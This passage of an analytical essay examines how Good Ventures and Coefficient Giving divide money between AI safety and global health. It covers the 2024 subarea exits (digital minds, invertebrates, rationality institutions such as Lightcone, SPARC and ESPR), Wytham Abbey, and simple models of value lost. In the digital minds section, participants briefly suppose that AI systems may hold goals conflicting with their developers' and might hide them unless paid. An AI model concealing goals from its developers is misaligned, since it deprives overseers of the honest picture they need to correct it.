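The series also seems to be broader than its name. Coefficient Giving's examples of its growing support include $68 million for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads AI governance and policy, helped recommend that grant. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen treat policy and technical safeguards as part of the same effort. Until Coefficient Giving clarifies what the series covers, the series is not a sound basis for judging whether policy groups got their share of the increase.

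The totals count commitments, which can cover several years. Epoch AI's $68 million is for three years, and the research lab Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two. Coefficient Giving also approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. AI safety groups will therefore spend much less than $1 billion of this money in 2026.

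### Health and AI grow together

In December 2025, Coefficient Giving reported that Good Ventures' assets had risen by about 50% since the end of 2023 and that the foundation wanted to give faster. It set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 and expected this to be a little over 10% of its giving that year, which implies a total somewhat less than $1.75 billion. In March 2026, it still thought AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because its staff might spend their time helping to start organisations that could use large sums later.

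Both portfolios then grew far more than planned. In July, Coefficient Giving raised the $175 million to $1 billion (Coefficient Giving 2026, *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*). It also halved its GHW bar, so a health project can now spend $100 per year of healthy life it provides, up from about $50. In August alone, it committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025.

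In September, *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (Coefficient Giving, 2026) described an expansion across the funder's entire health and wellbeing portfolio. It called the increase a "one-off surge", but at the end of November Reid announced another $3.5 billion for GiveWell's recommendations in 2027 and 2028, including $2 billion for malaria.

If Good Ventures had only raised AI's share of its spending, health funding would have fallen. Health funding rose at the same time, so its total spending must have risen.

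The shares also changed, and the figure of a little over 10% for GiveWell's recommendations lasted only seven months. Even if all other giving had doubled from the level planned in December, the $1 billion for those recommendations would be about 24% of the new total. But money for GiveWell's recommendations also takes time to grant, and by the end of November the 2026 commitment had funded 30 grants worth about $373 million.

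Coefficient Giving says it is spending faster mainly because it expects more money later, from Good Ventures and others. A dollar does more good now if other donors will fund many of the same health projects in a few years. Grantees also need time to grow before the larger sums arrive. Reid adds that Tuna and Moskovitz have long wanted to spend faster. Progress in AI is another reason, since a world that AI has made much richer may need less help with global health.

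The couple's investment in Anthropic may also matter. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the couple moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a non-profit in early 2025. Their spokesman would not name the non-profit, so it is unclear how much of this money has reached Coefficient Giving's grantees.

### Evidence that the split still matters

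None of this proves that the present split is right for AI. In its March 2026 letter, Coefficient Giving acknowledged that it still faced "some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds", even though nearly every fund's budget had grown. It did not say which funds had lost out. Coefficient Giving has not published the exact shares, so outsiders cannot check how close AI spending is to any limit.

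In July, Coefficient Giving also wrote of spending down "a fixed pot of GHW funding" faster, which suggests that some capital is reserved for health. If AI has its own pot, the funder can spend both pots faster at once, and the fixed share would not limit AI spending until the AI pot was nearly empty. In the example of the $10 billion funder, a 40% share gives AI $4 billion, which would last less than five years at $1 billion a year. A share that seems not to limit AI spending in 2026 could therefore start to limit it around 2030, or earlier if spending keeps growing.

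Money sometimes moves between the two sides, so the reserves are not completely separate. In *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, the Against Malaria Foundation (2026) announced that it would benefit from investments Coefficient Giving had made in those two fields. In this case the transfer favours health, because money made through AI and biosecurity will pay for malaria nets.

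Coefficient Giving compares health projects with one another much more carefully than it compares health with AI. It raised GiveWell's budget partly to bring GiveWell's funding bar closer to its own, but it cannot match health and AI in the same way because its bar for global catastrophic risks is not expressed as a number. When a commenter on Karnofsky's post asked in 2023 how much the longtermist bar had risen, the reply was that Open Philanthropy had no good estimate, and that the difficulty of making one was a large part of why it had ranked grants instead of scoring them.

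Open Philanthropy usually assumes that marginal value falls in proportion to total funding. On that assumption, if AI safety's total funding nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026, as the Coefficient Giving series did, the next dollar would do only about 35% as much good as before. The GHW bar fell to 50% of its previous level, so any advantage AI had over health would have shrunk by about 30%. This rough estimate assumes that AI's opportunities stayed the same, but Coefficient Giving thinks they improved a great deal. It also depends on other donors, whose AI giving may have grown more slowly.

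The people who run the system disagree about one reason for dividing the money. Berger sees modest extra value in supporting GiveWell's safer, better-evidenced grants as a form of worldview diversification. Reid, who leads the health portfolio, thinks the cost-effectiveness estimates already capture those benefits. Even on Berger's view, the extra value can hardly explain most of the $1 billion.

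### Critics of the level and of the split

Much of the criticism of Open Philanthropy has been about how little it gave to AI safety, and has not blamed how it divided money between causes. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that technical AI safety had received "surprisingly little" support and had perhaps one full-time grantmaker. Peter Favaloro, who makes those grants, agreed that a shortage of grantmakers had limited the grants too much over the previous year or two. But he said that when the team looked for projects it was missing, it was also surprised by how few excellent ones were ready for funding. If he is right, a larger share would have left more money unspent.

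Favaloro was describing the period before the increases of 2025 and 2026, and he had an obvious reason to defend his team's judgement of what counted as excellent. Those increases support his claim about staffing more than his claim about a lack of projects, because a team that could give away $157 million in 2025 had probably overlooked, or judged too strictly, some projects that already existed in 2024.

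Dalva's complaint about the extra money for GiveWell is closer to a criticism of the split. One reply is that Good Ventures has enough money for both causes. A better one is that Coefficient Giving is short of staff time, which it named in September 2026 as the main thing stopping it from doing more on AI and biosecurity. It can add hundreds of millions of dollars to GiveWell's recommendations with few extra staff, because GiveWell chooses the projects. If Good Ventures moved the new malaria money to AI safety, much of it would have to wait until someone could find and assess the grants. Dalva's objection will become stronger if Coefficient Giving hires enough people to spend more on AI and the shares stay the same.

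## How refusing a subarea creates a gap

In March 2024, Open Philanthropy announced that it would try to double its spending on global catastrophic risks. Three months later, Good Ventures decided to stop funding several kinds of work, including some in AI. It still planned to give more each year to its existing focus areas, so it was not short of money.

### The exits of June 2024

The sub-causes that Good Ventures left made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It did not close any whole programme. It dropped its plans to enter new causes in the near term, at least by default. Good Ventures stressed that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

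A cut can be small for the funder and still take most of a grantee's income. For a funder that gives $800 million a year, 5% comes to $40 million. Shrimp Welfare Project, which supplies the shrimp industry with electrical stunners, got 80–90% of its money from Open Philanthropy, as the group explained in reply to a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*

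Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the sub-causes. Berger gave one example, research on "digital minds", meaning AI systems that might be conscious or have interests that matter for their own sake. Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore this as a new focus area, so Good Ventures was mostly declining to enter a new field. Open Philanthropy had funded such research at least once before, through a grant it counted as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. Longterm Wiki's *Mila — Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces Open Philanthropy's record of that grant, which gave CAN$295,900 to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, for a project on AI consciousness.

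Forum readers inferred that the list also included the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp and insects, and perhaps gene editing. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, said it had lost its funding too.

One reader worried that Good Ventures was taking money from animal welfare to spend it on AI. Someone replied that the farm animal welfare budget was not changing, and that money from the abandoned strategies would go to other strategies in the same field. The money therefore went to neighbouring subareas, whereas under a cap it would have left the cause altogether.

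Good Ventures acknowledged it was "very likely" passing up significant opportunities to do good. It hoped other donors would take some of them on.

### Moskovitz's reasons

Good Ventures said it made the exits because its leaders had limited time. Each new cause and sub-cause took a lot of their attention, which they had not planned for when they expanded. They now wanted fewer strategies, ones they felt "more bought in" on.

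Moskovitz explained more fully in a long forum discussion that he spends some energy on nearly every cause area, that this energy is finite, and that it is harder to spend where he lacks conviction. He said the couple's political work in the United States, for example, made him anxious about retaliation, but he believed in it and put up with the anxiety. He had also thought about insect welfare for a long time without becoming convinced that it deserved support ahead of chickens, cows or pigs, and he preferred to let someone who felt strongly about it take over.

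A subarea may take about as much of a leader's attention whether it gets $2 million or $75 million. Suppose each one takes 20 hours a year from the funder's leaders. One can use $75 million at an average of 12 units of good per dollar, producing 900 million units, or 45 million per hour. Another can use only $2 million, but at 20 units per dollar, producing 40 million units, or 2 million per hour. Leaders who run out of hours before money will drop the second, even though it does more good per dollar. This matches Moskovitz's complaint that insect welfare cost little in itself but there were more and more small areas like it.

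For years, Moskovitz saved time by trusting his advisers. He stopped partly because he felt responsible for whatever his money supported. He did not want to discover that he had "paid for the platform" of somebody he loathed. In San Francisco, people blamed Moskovitz and his wife for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney for whom Moskovitz had not voted. The only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work to a group that later backed Boudin. Good Ventures' explanation did little to change the story.

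Moskovitz told the Boudin story in reply to a suggestion that Good Ventures endow an independent organisation to make the more unusual grants. He had once proposed the same thing, but his team told him that critics would still hold him and his wife responsible for every grant.

He had also tried to deal with the problem grant by grant, but he wrote that this failed because his impression of a grant when he approved it was a poor guide to how it would turn out. He did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough either. So he ruled out whole areas, choosing those that combined "low conviction" with the "highest pain potential". Ruling out a whole area saves attention because nobody has to examine the proposals in it, good or bad.

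Many readers took all this as a polite way of describing public relations. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, guessed that the couple objected to work that could hurt their reputation or was "weird" enough to cause them other problems. Moskovitz at first called this basically right, and added that digital minds research could also hurt the wider movement by suggesting that people worried about AI fear conscious machines like those in the *Terminator* films. When readers concluded that he was mainly protecting his image, he took the remark back. He called "PR risk" too narrow a frame and said that energy, attention, tolerance for stress and political influence were more limited than money. Habryka replied that he had never meant public relations alone.

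Reputation was clearly one of the concerns, because the *Terminator* example is about what the public would think. But it does not explain the refusal to fund insect welfare, where Moskovitz mentioned only that the money and effort could have gone to other animals.

He also wrote that he generally believed the abandoned areas were valuable in expectation, and that he would rather forgo that potential value than continue as before. Taken with Good Ventures' own statement, this comes close to a funding gap in the strict sense. Low conviction complicates that conclusion, because a donor who doubts that insects deserve support ahead of chickens is partly judging the merits, and some of those grants may never have met his standards for funding.

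### From a refusal to a shortage

The best-documented effect is the direct loss of grants. Several organisations described their losses in answer to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, said that farmed invertebrates and wild animals had accounted for much of its supported work over the previous 18 months. The Arthropoda Foundation was formed to help scientists who study insect sentience and had relied on Open Philanthropy, but it had not yet replaced all the money. The evidence is weaker for AI. Rethink Priorities thought it had also lost significant funding for work on digital sentience, but its representative called this estimate speculative.

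A refusal could also discourage work that Good Ventures was never asked to fund. For example, suppose a research group gets $3 million a year from Good Ventures for ordinary AI safety work, and another donor offers to pay the full $100,000 cost of a study of AI consciousness. If the group sees a 5% chance that doing the study would lose it the $3 million, its expected loss is $150,000, which is more than the donor is offering, so it turns the offer down and the study does not happen.

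The claim that grantees behave this way is unproven. Habryka expected the exits to have a large chilling effect on people who think about unusual questions, but none of the organisations that answered the forum question described dropping a project out of fear. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because a group that had dropped a project for that reason would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

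There is better evidence that the refusals affected the advisers. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy would now set a higher bar for recommending grants that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention, and that programme staff would face more constraints. Moskovitz accepted Habryka's impression of the mood among those staff and conceded that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He had not intended this effect and promised to try to reduce it.

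People disagree about how far the advisers' own opinions moved. One anonymous participant said that staff had heard that certain areas were closed, but not that they should look for another donor. The participant suspected that some of Open Philanthropy's leaders also wanted to drop those areas. Berger replied that the organisation would gladly work in them if a new funder came forward, and pointed out that his announcement had invited such funders twice.

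Habryka doubted that a new donor could get independent advice from the same staff. The public would connect their grants with Moskovitz, so the staff would still have reason to consider his preferences. Habryka thought a large new donor would do better to set up a separate organisation. Moskovitz replied that his power came from the lack of other donors, not from formal control, and offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board or enlarge it to dilute his vote. If he is right, the pressure on staff should ease as other donors supply more of the money.

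Some of the groups that lost grants found a temporary replacement donor. The Navigation Fund, a foundation, agreed to support Wild Animal Initiative, Shrimp Welfare Project and Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026. Shrimp Welfare Project's grant from Open Philanthropy already ran to the end of 2025, so the new commitment added about one year of funding.

Without a list of the refused subareas, donors had a harder time finding the gaps. Those who read Berger's announcement learned that digital minds research needed money, but they had to rely on rumours and comment threads for the rest. Moskovitz declined to explain individual decisions because every detail gave people more to attack. He later clarified that he meant attacks from effective altruists, who argued with him in public and in private messages about exactly which work to exclude.

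Moskovitz and Habryka also disagreed about how the exits would affect the supply of donors. Habryka believed that unusual research had attracted people such as Jaan Tallinn, and that giving it up would drive them away. Moskovitz had watched the movement become less appealing to other funders as it expanded into more areas, and thought the two were related. Neither offered figures. Both could be right about different donors, since neglected questions attract some people and put off others.

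### The model with one subarea left out

The earlier model of a funder with $1,000 million can give a rough idea of the damage. Without the cap, AI gets its best share of $750 million, or $75 million for each of its ten subareas.

Now the funder refuses one of them and divides its $75 million among the other nine, which rise to about $83.3 million each. One subarea in ten is slightly more than Good Ventures' limit of less than 10% of a focus area. Suppose that outside donors, who gave nothing before, put $5 million into the refused subarea. The total changes by:

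0.3 ln(5 ÷ 75) + 9 × 0.3 ln(83.3 ÷ 75) = −0.81 + 0.28 = −0.53

The loss of 0.53 units is almost the same as the 0.52 lost under the 50% cap, although the cap cut AI's total funding by $250 million and the exclusion left it unchanged. The close match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but the reason for the large loss is general. The refused subarea loses its best projects, while the other nine spend the extra money on projects that had only just missed out.

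The result depends mostly on how much outside donors give.

| Outside money for the refused subarea ($m) | Next dollar there compared with next dollar elsewhere in AI | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 times | 1.01 |
| 5 | 17 times | 0.53 |
| 10 | 8.3 times | 0.32 |
| 25 | 3.3 times | 0.05 |
| 29 | 2.9 times | 0 |

Outside funding of $25 million nearly eliminates the loss, and $29 million fully restores the total. Offsetting the loss from the 50% cap would take about $95 million. An exclusion is therefore much cheaper for other donors to offset than the cap, provided that such donors exist and know where the gap is.

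Logarithms exaggerate the damage when funding is close to zero. If outside donors gave nothing, the formula would produce an infinite loss, which is absurd because some people work on neglected questions unpaid or on a university salary. If such work is worth $10 million a year in every subarea and outside donors give $5 million, the exclusion causes a loss of about 0.27 units and the 50% cap a loss of about 0.35, so the cap is now more harmful.

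A funder who has low conviction in a subarea, and is right about it, loses less by refusing it. If the refused subarea is only half as valuable as the others, the funder would have given it about $39 million, and under the original formula the loss from excluding it is 0.16 units instead of 0.53. The model counts only money, but Moskovitz would also count the attention he saves, which he can give to the nine areas he still supports.

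A funder that excludes one subarea may turn down a project there while funding weaker ones in other subareas. In the model, the funder used to require 0.004 units per million dollars from every AI project. It now accepts about 0.0036 in the nine favoured subareas and refuses projects worth 0.06 in the tenth.

Outside donors should find unusually good projects. Coefficient Giving estimated that it could offer them AI safety grants 2–5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones. The model predicts the same range if outside donors supply between about $17 million and $42 million. This is only a loose match, because Coefficient Giving had other reasons for its estimate besides the exclusions.

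### Digital minds before and after the reopening

Other donors funded digital minds research before Good Ventures returned to it. In May 2025, Longview Philanthropy started the Digital Sentience Consortium with The Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures. *Digital sentience funding opportunities* describes its research fellowships, career-change fellowships and money for applied projects. Longview's *Request for Proposals* invited people to start new organisations and said they might get free operational help from Longview. According to The Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital minds in 2025*, this was the first large-scale funding call devoted to the field.

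On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was again willing to support digital minds work that Open Philanthropy's staff recommended. Open Philanthropy had not yet decided which team would handle the subject or whether to invite applications. Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of projects in right-of-centre AI policy and in a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy and futurism, but only case by case, and Open Philanthropy hoped to give clearer guidance later. It did not consider this a huge change in practice, because it now worked with enough other donors to fund the most promising projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures.

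If Good Ventures is open to a field, a programme officer can look for projects and build up knowledge of it. If it decides case by case, the officer still risks a refusal each time and so is still somewhat discouraged from looking. The announcement did not name invertebrates or wild animals.

News of the change spread slowly. In its review of 2025, The Digital Minds Newsletter said only that Good Ventures "appears now open" to such work.

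Whether the earlier refusal left a real gap depends on how urgent the research was. Some participants in the 2024 discussion thought that most questions about digital minds could wait until AI matched human abilities, when they would be easier to reason about. Others thought the research was directly linked to safety. One suggested that people might pay AI systems to reveal goals that conflict with their developers' goals, which requires some idea of what the systems want. A sceptic answered that an AI system would suspect a trick, and that tricking it would probably be easier than making an honest offer it could believe.

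Moskovitz did not dispute that digital minds matter morally. He wrote in 2024 that AI safety already kept him fully occupied, that the field of digital minds needed little money at that stage, and that he hoped another funder would take it on. The consortium roughly did so about 11 months after the exits.

By then, money was no longer the main obstacle. In 2026, Longview ran a second round, with typical project grants of $50,000 to $2 million and research fellowships worth $55,000 to $150,000 a year. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2026) names the small number of people in the field as the main bottleneck. It also says that research applying theories of consciousness to AI systems should be at least ten times larger. Among people hoping to move into the field, Longview gave priority to those who could not easily do the work without its support or whose existing funding was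 restricted.

This shortage of people may be partly a delayed effect of the shortage of money, because researchers take years to train and few will commit to a subject that might lose its funder. But digital minds was a tiny field well before June 2024, so the refusal can explain only part of the shortage of people.

The newer call also had different priorities. *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026) prioritizes work on what it would mean for an AI system to experience something as good or bad, which gets less attention than whether it is conscious. It also prioritizes work on how AI agents trade and interact with one another, which had become more pressing as they acted more independently. A field that goes without funding for a year may therefore miss questions that become urgent during that year, and later funding cannot fully make up for that.

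### Macrostrategy inside and outside the funder

Macrostrategy is research on which large choices matter most for the long-run future, such as the order in which powerful technologies should arrive. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford did influential work on it, and Habryka listed it among the subjects that had drawn thoughtful people and donors to AI safety.

By 2026, Coefficient Giving was hiring people to do such research itself. Its *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists* lists "original strategy and macrostrategy research" among the tasks of the Short Timelines Special Projects team, led by Claire Zabel. The team prepares for the possibility that transformative AI arrives soon. Its members choose research questions, write memos meant to change how Coefficient Giving, other funders and decision-makers think, and then turn the conclusions into new programmes or hires.

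Coefficient Giving's in-house research shows that the organisation values the subject, but not that independent researchers can get money for it. It uses the organisation's own staff and does not require Good Ventures to take responsibility for an outside group. It may also compete with outside groups for staff. An independent institute that wants to study the same questions still needs Good Ventures to approve its particular case, or another donor to fund it.

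## Rationalist community institutions

A funder can decline research subjects such as digital minds and macrostrategy and still support an organisation's other work. That is harder when the funder stops funding a community. According to Oliver Habryka, Good Ventures gave up areas including "rationality community building" in 2024, and some of the institutions it had supported there do many kinds of work.

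### What the institutions do

LessWrong is the rationalist community's main forum. Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, runs both LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where safety researchers publish and criticise technical work. Lightcone also owns Lighthaven, a conference campus in Berkeley, and built the software that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to compare grants. In 2025 it designed the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress.

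The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) is a two-week program that teaches talented high-school students quantitative and reasoning skills. The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR) is a similar program for mathematically gifted people aged 16 to 20. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs reasoning workshops, helped start ESPR and run SPARC. Habryka also mentions Czech groups that build communities around AI safety and rationality, but gives no amounts or dates.

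Supporters value these institutions mainly for bringing people into AI safety and helping them exchange ideas. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Center for Applied Rationality General Support* that it supported CFAR's workshops mainly because they drew people towards effective altruism, and that CFAR wanted more people to work on AI risk. LessWrong's supporters say newcomers can now learn the field from its written discussions, whereas they once had to know the right researchers personally.

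In 2020, Open Philanthropy tried to measure such effects by asking about 200 people whose work on catastrophic risks it considered promising what had helped them get there. It weighted the answers by how much good it expected each person to do, then compared them with what each organisation cost. In the five results Lightcone has published, a point of impact cost $9 at SPARC, $46 at LessWrong, $88 at the careers service 80,000 Hours, $223 at the Centre for Effective Altruism and $273 at CFAR. A funder that drops all rationalist projects therefore gives up both SPARC, the cheapest of the five per point, and CFAR, the most expensive.

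These numbers are rough. Volunteers do most of SPARC's work, and the $9 leaves out the value of their time. Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy who had worked on several of Lightcone's grants, pointed out that the survey only reached people who had ended up in the field, so it was bad at detecting harm. Rose still thought LessWrong's effect had been strongly positive. But he guessed that the value of extra money fell perhaps 3 to 10 times more steeply there than at many other grantees, because users write most of what makes the site useful.

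### What they received and what they lost

Support for SPARC began with $304,000 over two years in May 2016, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality*. A list of grants with the same title includes another $560,000 in 2018 and $700,000 in 2022. In August 2024, two months after Good Ventures announced its exits, SPARC received $180,000 for its operations, which Good Ventures' *SPARC* calls an "exit grant".

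In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave ESPR $340,000 over two years while it was still part of CFAR. Open Philanthropy explained in *Center for Applied Rationality European Summer Program on Rationality* that it hoped the programme would point students towards important problems. After ESPR became independent, Open Philanthropy recommended another $510,000 over two years. ESPR's largest grant was $4,715,000, which Open Philanthropy said would also pay for a residency in London for former students.

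Open Philanthropy gave LessWrong $300,000 in April 2020 and another $460,000 later. The grants grew once Lightcone became the grantee. In September 2022, Open Philanthropy awarded Lightcone $4.5 million over two years for its Berkeley offices and the forum, according to *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support*.

The next award, in October 2023, was a partial withdrawal. Good Ventures' *Lightcone Infrastructure* lists $2.96 million over two years, made up of $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory new projects and a $370,000 exit grant for the rest of Lightcone's work. By late 2024 Lightcone had about $200,000 in the bank, and Habryka told readers that no more money would come from Good Ventures.

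Good Ventures' exit was only one reason Lightcone ran short of money. FTX had been another of its three big funders. After FTX collapsed, Lightcone returned about half of what the FTX Future Fund had given it and spent another 15% on legal fees. Its yearly budget began falling in 2023, before the June 2024 exits, and went from $8 million to $3 million.

Individuals replaced part of the money. In 2023, the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also kept giving. Longterm Wiki's *Grant ASUgIfQ3EV* (2026) lists $513,500 from Jaan Tallinn in the fund's 2024 round.

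The Survival and Flourishing Fund could not easily take over from Good Ventures, though. About half of the people who recommend its grants have had to recuse themselves from decisions on Lightcone because they are friends with its staff. Tallinn had also helped pay for Lightcone's settlement with FTX's bankruptcy estate, and in return he gives only half of what the fund recommends for Lightcone until he has recovered $1.29 million. For the 2026 fundraiser, this cut the fund's matching rate from 25% to 12.5%.

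Lightcone now depends on yearly public appeals.

| Appeal | Needed to avoid closure or deep cuts | Needed for normal operations | Raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| For 2025 | $2 million | $3 million | over $2.1 million |
| For 2026 | $1.4 million | $2 million | $1.46 million by June 2026 |

The figure for June 2026 comes from Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, a donation page that may not count gifts made in other ways. If the figure is nearly complete, Lightcone raised enough to survive but not to continue as before. Lightcone needed less for 2026 because it no longer had to make an overdue $1 million interest payment on Lighthaven, which nearly covers its own costs through event fees.

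Some of the work that suffered was meant to help other donors. The software Lightcone built for the Survival and Flourishing Fund has guided over $100 million in donations, but Habryka said Lightcone did less of this work in 2025, largely for lack of money. Open Philanthropy had declined to fund it even before the exits. Habryka accepted that leaving Tallinn to pay was "not a crazy decision", since Tallinn was the main user, but he had hoped the tools would attract new donors. Moskovitz replied that he also wanted more donors, and took a good deal of responsibility for the time lost.

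It is less clear who replaced the money at SPARC and ESPR. One possible source is the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which was willing to support programmes for teenagers, according to someone who works there and answered *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*

### Losing one grant or all of them

Habryka claims that Good Ventures stopped paying for rationality work. He also says that an organisation doing such work can lose support for everything else it does, however good, unless the rationality work is a very small part. He says several Open Philanthropy staff confirmed this to him, and he gives Lightcone, SPARC, ESPR and the Czech groups as examples.

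If he is right, the exclusion leaves a much larger funding gap than it seems to. An organisation might spend 10% of its $3 million budget on rationality events. Other donors would have to find $300,000 if the funder refused only the events, but $3 million if it refused the whole organisation, and most of that would be for work the funder doesn't object to. The organisation could also keep the other $2.7 million by cancelling the events, so the funder's rule may end them even when another donor would pay for them.

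In its October 2023 grant to Lightcone, the funder kept paying for LessWrong but dropped most of Lightcone's other projects, which shows that it could separate the two at the time. LessWrong lost its support as well in 2024. That doesn't prove Habryka's claim, because LessWrong is the centre of the rationalist community, and Good Ventures may have widened the list of things it did not want to fund to include it.

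A better test would be whether Lightcone could still get money for the Alignment Forum alone, or for public writing on AI risk such as the *AI 2027* website. Habryka thinks it could not, and wrote in late 2025 that Coefficient Giving still seemed to have "some kind of blacklist" for Lightcone. He does not describe a separate application for either project. Good Ventures did not mention rationality when it partially reopened its funding that October.

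SPARC and ESPR are weaker examples. They mostly teach applied rationality, so neither has a large unrelated part that could have kept its funding. Their students' ages could also explain their losses. The person who runs Leaf, another programme for teenagers, reported in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* that Open Philanthropy had stopped making community-building grants aimed at high-school students or minors. That policy would cover all of SPARC and part of ESPR, whether or not they were rationalist.

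Rethink Priorities' experience is some evidence against a general rule. Its representative described losing support for its work on the abandoned subjects but did not report losing support for everything else.

Habryka also has an interest in being believed, because he made the argument while asking readers for donations, and a charity looks better to donors if its main funder left for reasons unrelated to the quality of the charity's work. He has also said that he considers the combined giving of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures quite bad for the world.

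Two people on the funder's side support parts of his account. When Habryka called the policy a blacklist, Moskovitz resented what he took as an accusation of lying, but then agreed that "broad strokes were pragmatically needed". Rose wrote that because Good Ventures had left "this broad space", Open Philanthropy never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone. Neither said that one unwanted project disqualifies a whole organisation, but their statements together make it likely that Good Ventures ruled out Lightcone as a whole, without weighing its projects one by one.

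Rose also wrote that he was not sure what Open Philanthropy would have decided. This makes it hard to call Lightcone's shortfall a funding gap in the strict sense. Habryka says that none of his past funders have lowered their opinion of Lightcone, but funders can think well of LessWrong's record without concluding that its next $2 million meets their standard for funding. Some people who like Lightcone have similar doubts. One reader called LessWrong a clear success but was unsure whether giving it more money was a good use of funds. A donor gave $3,000 out of gratitude while suspecting that money beyond what Lightcone needed to avoid large cuts would do more good elsewhere.

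### Community norms and responsibility

Moskovitz's main objection was to the community's norms, especially "decoupling", the habit of judging an idea without regard to who holds it or what else it might imply. He thought rationalists used it, even in other groups' spaces, to make room for people and opinions he did not want to support. He wrote that he could not choose the effective altruism movement's norms but could choose whether to "fuel" them, and that rationalists who wanted complete freedom in how they spent money should find funders who believed in their approach.

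In the discussion of lost funding, someone connected with Manifest, a forecasting festival held at Lighthaven, suspected that the festival's choice of speakers had made Open Philanthropy see it as a reputational risk. Another participant replied that they thought the real problem was that the community attracted people with racist views. Moskovitz did not name the people he had in mind.

This objection helps to explain why he might refuse to fund a whole organisation. He already felt responsible for any platform his money paid for. A grant restricted to software for LessWrong still helps to keep the forum running for everyone who posts there, and it frees other donations for events. Funding only the good projects would address a worry about wasting money, but it would do little for a funder who feels responsible for the community's choices.

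Habryka answered that he did not want complete freedom. He wanted Moskovitz or his advisers to judge Lightcone by its effect on AI risk, which they all wanted to reduce, and he thought it extreme to shut out an entire community. Another reader disputed the facts, saying that LessWrong had little deliberately provocative talk, about as much as the Effective Altruism Forum. Moskovitz replied to Habryka that he could not get to know everyone involved and had disagreed with the results too often to trust them by default. He said he was "only trying to get back into integrity" with his own values.

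Habryka's case depends on how much good Lightcone's work does. Moskovitz could accept all of it and still decline to fund the work himself, so a better estimate of Lightcone's impact would not settle their disagreement.

### Wytham Abbey

Wytham Abbey shows how hard it is to tell from outside whether a project failed because of cost or reputation. It was a venue for the wider effective altruism movement rather than for rationalists specifically, but it had much the same purpose as Lighthaven. Open Philanthropy recommended about $23.2 million to the charity Effective Ventures to buy, renovate and run it, according to Longterm Wiki's *Effective Ventures Foundation*. The two organisations agreed at the outset to sell it if it proved less cost-effective than the alternatives.

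In early 2024, Open Philanthropy asked for the building to be sold. Berger said this was because it had raised its bar for grants after FTX's collapse. He did not think the original grant was a mistake just because it fell short of the new bar, since he thought a funder that never makes such grants is too cautious. But he regretted not objecting to the purchase at the time. He had not foreseen that people would mock the building as an "effective altruist castle" and that this would hurt groups that had no part in the decision. He now wanted a higher bar for anything that might look extravagant.

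In the comments on *Announcement on the future of Wytham Abbey*, Habryka doubted the official reason for the sale. He argued that it was very likely done for public relations, because the building would either stand empty for years or sell at a large loss. He also said that Open Philanthropy's staff had told him they now gave reputation much more weight.

Max Daniel, who led the evaluation for Open Philanthropy, rejected this and said the recommendation to sell was based mainly on a cost-effectiveness analysis. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had sought the money for the project, also understood that Open Philanthropy had properly compared costs and benefits. He had underestimated the cost of staff and maintenance, and the Abbey had hosted fewer excellent events than he had hoped. Even so, he was not sure he agreed with the sale. He thought keeping the Abbey might look unwise by 2026 but wise by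 the early 2030s.

Habryka then asked whether a moderately good result would have saved the Abbey. Cotton-Barratt thought it might have, partly because most of the reputational damage had already happened. This did not reassure Habryka, who wanted to know what Open Philanthropy would have done if the damage had still been going on.

The two explanations can also both be true. Suppose a venue does 12 units of good per dollar and the bar is 10. The venue still clears the bar if the bar rises to 11, or if bad publicity reduces the venue's good per dollar to 10.5, but not if both happen. The funder can then truthfully say that the venue fell below the bar, and a critic that it would have survived without the bad publicity.

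One commenter defended counting reputation in this way because a scandal can reduce how much good a movement can do. Cotton-Barratt thought reputation could reasonably decide a marginal grant but should not decide an important one. The sale was defensible by that standard, because Berger already considered the grant marginal.

The evidence that the funder judged the project on its merits is stronger for the Abbey than for Lightcone. The Abbey's funder had set a test in advance, and the person who carried it out has described the result. In Lightcone's case, Good Ventures exited before Open Philanthropy had reached a decision. Effective Ventures completed the sale of the Abbey in November 2025, about a year and a half after its funding was due to run out.

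## Right-leaning policy groups and political advocacy

In October 2025, Good Ventures partly reopened funding for some fields, including right-of-centre AI policy. Until then, people in AI safety had argued about how much of this work it refused to fund and whether the refusals did any damage. Many also complained that political advocacy of every kind got too little money.

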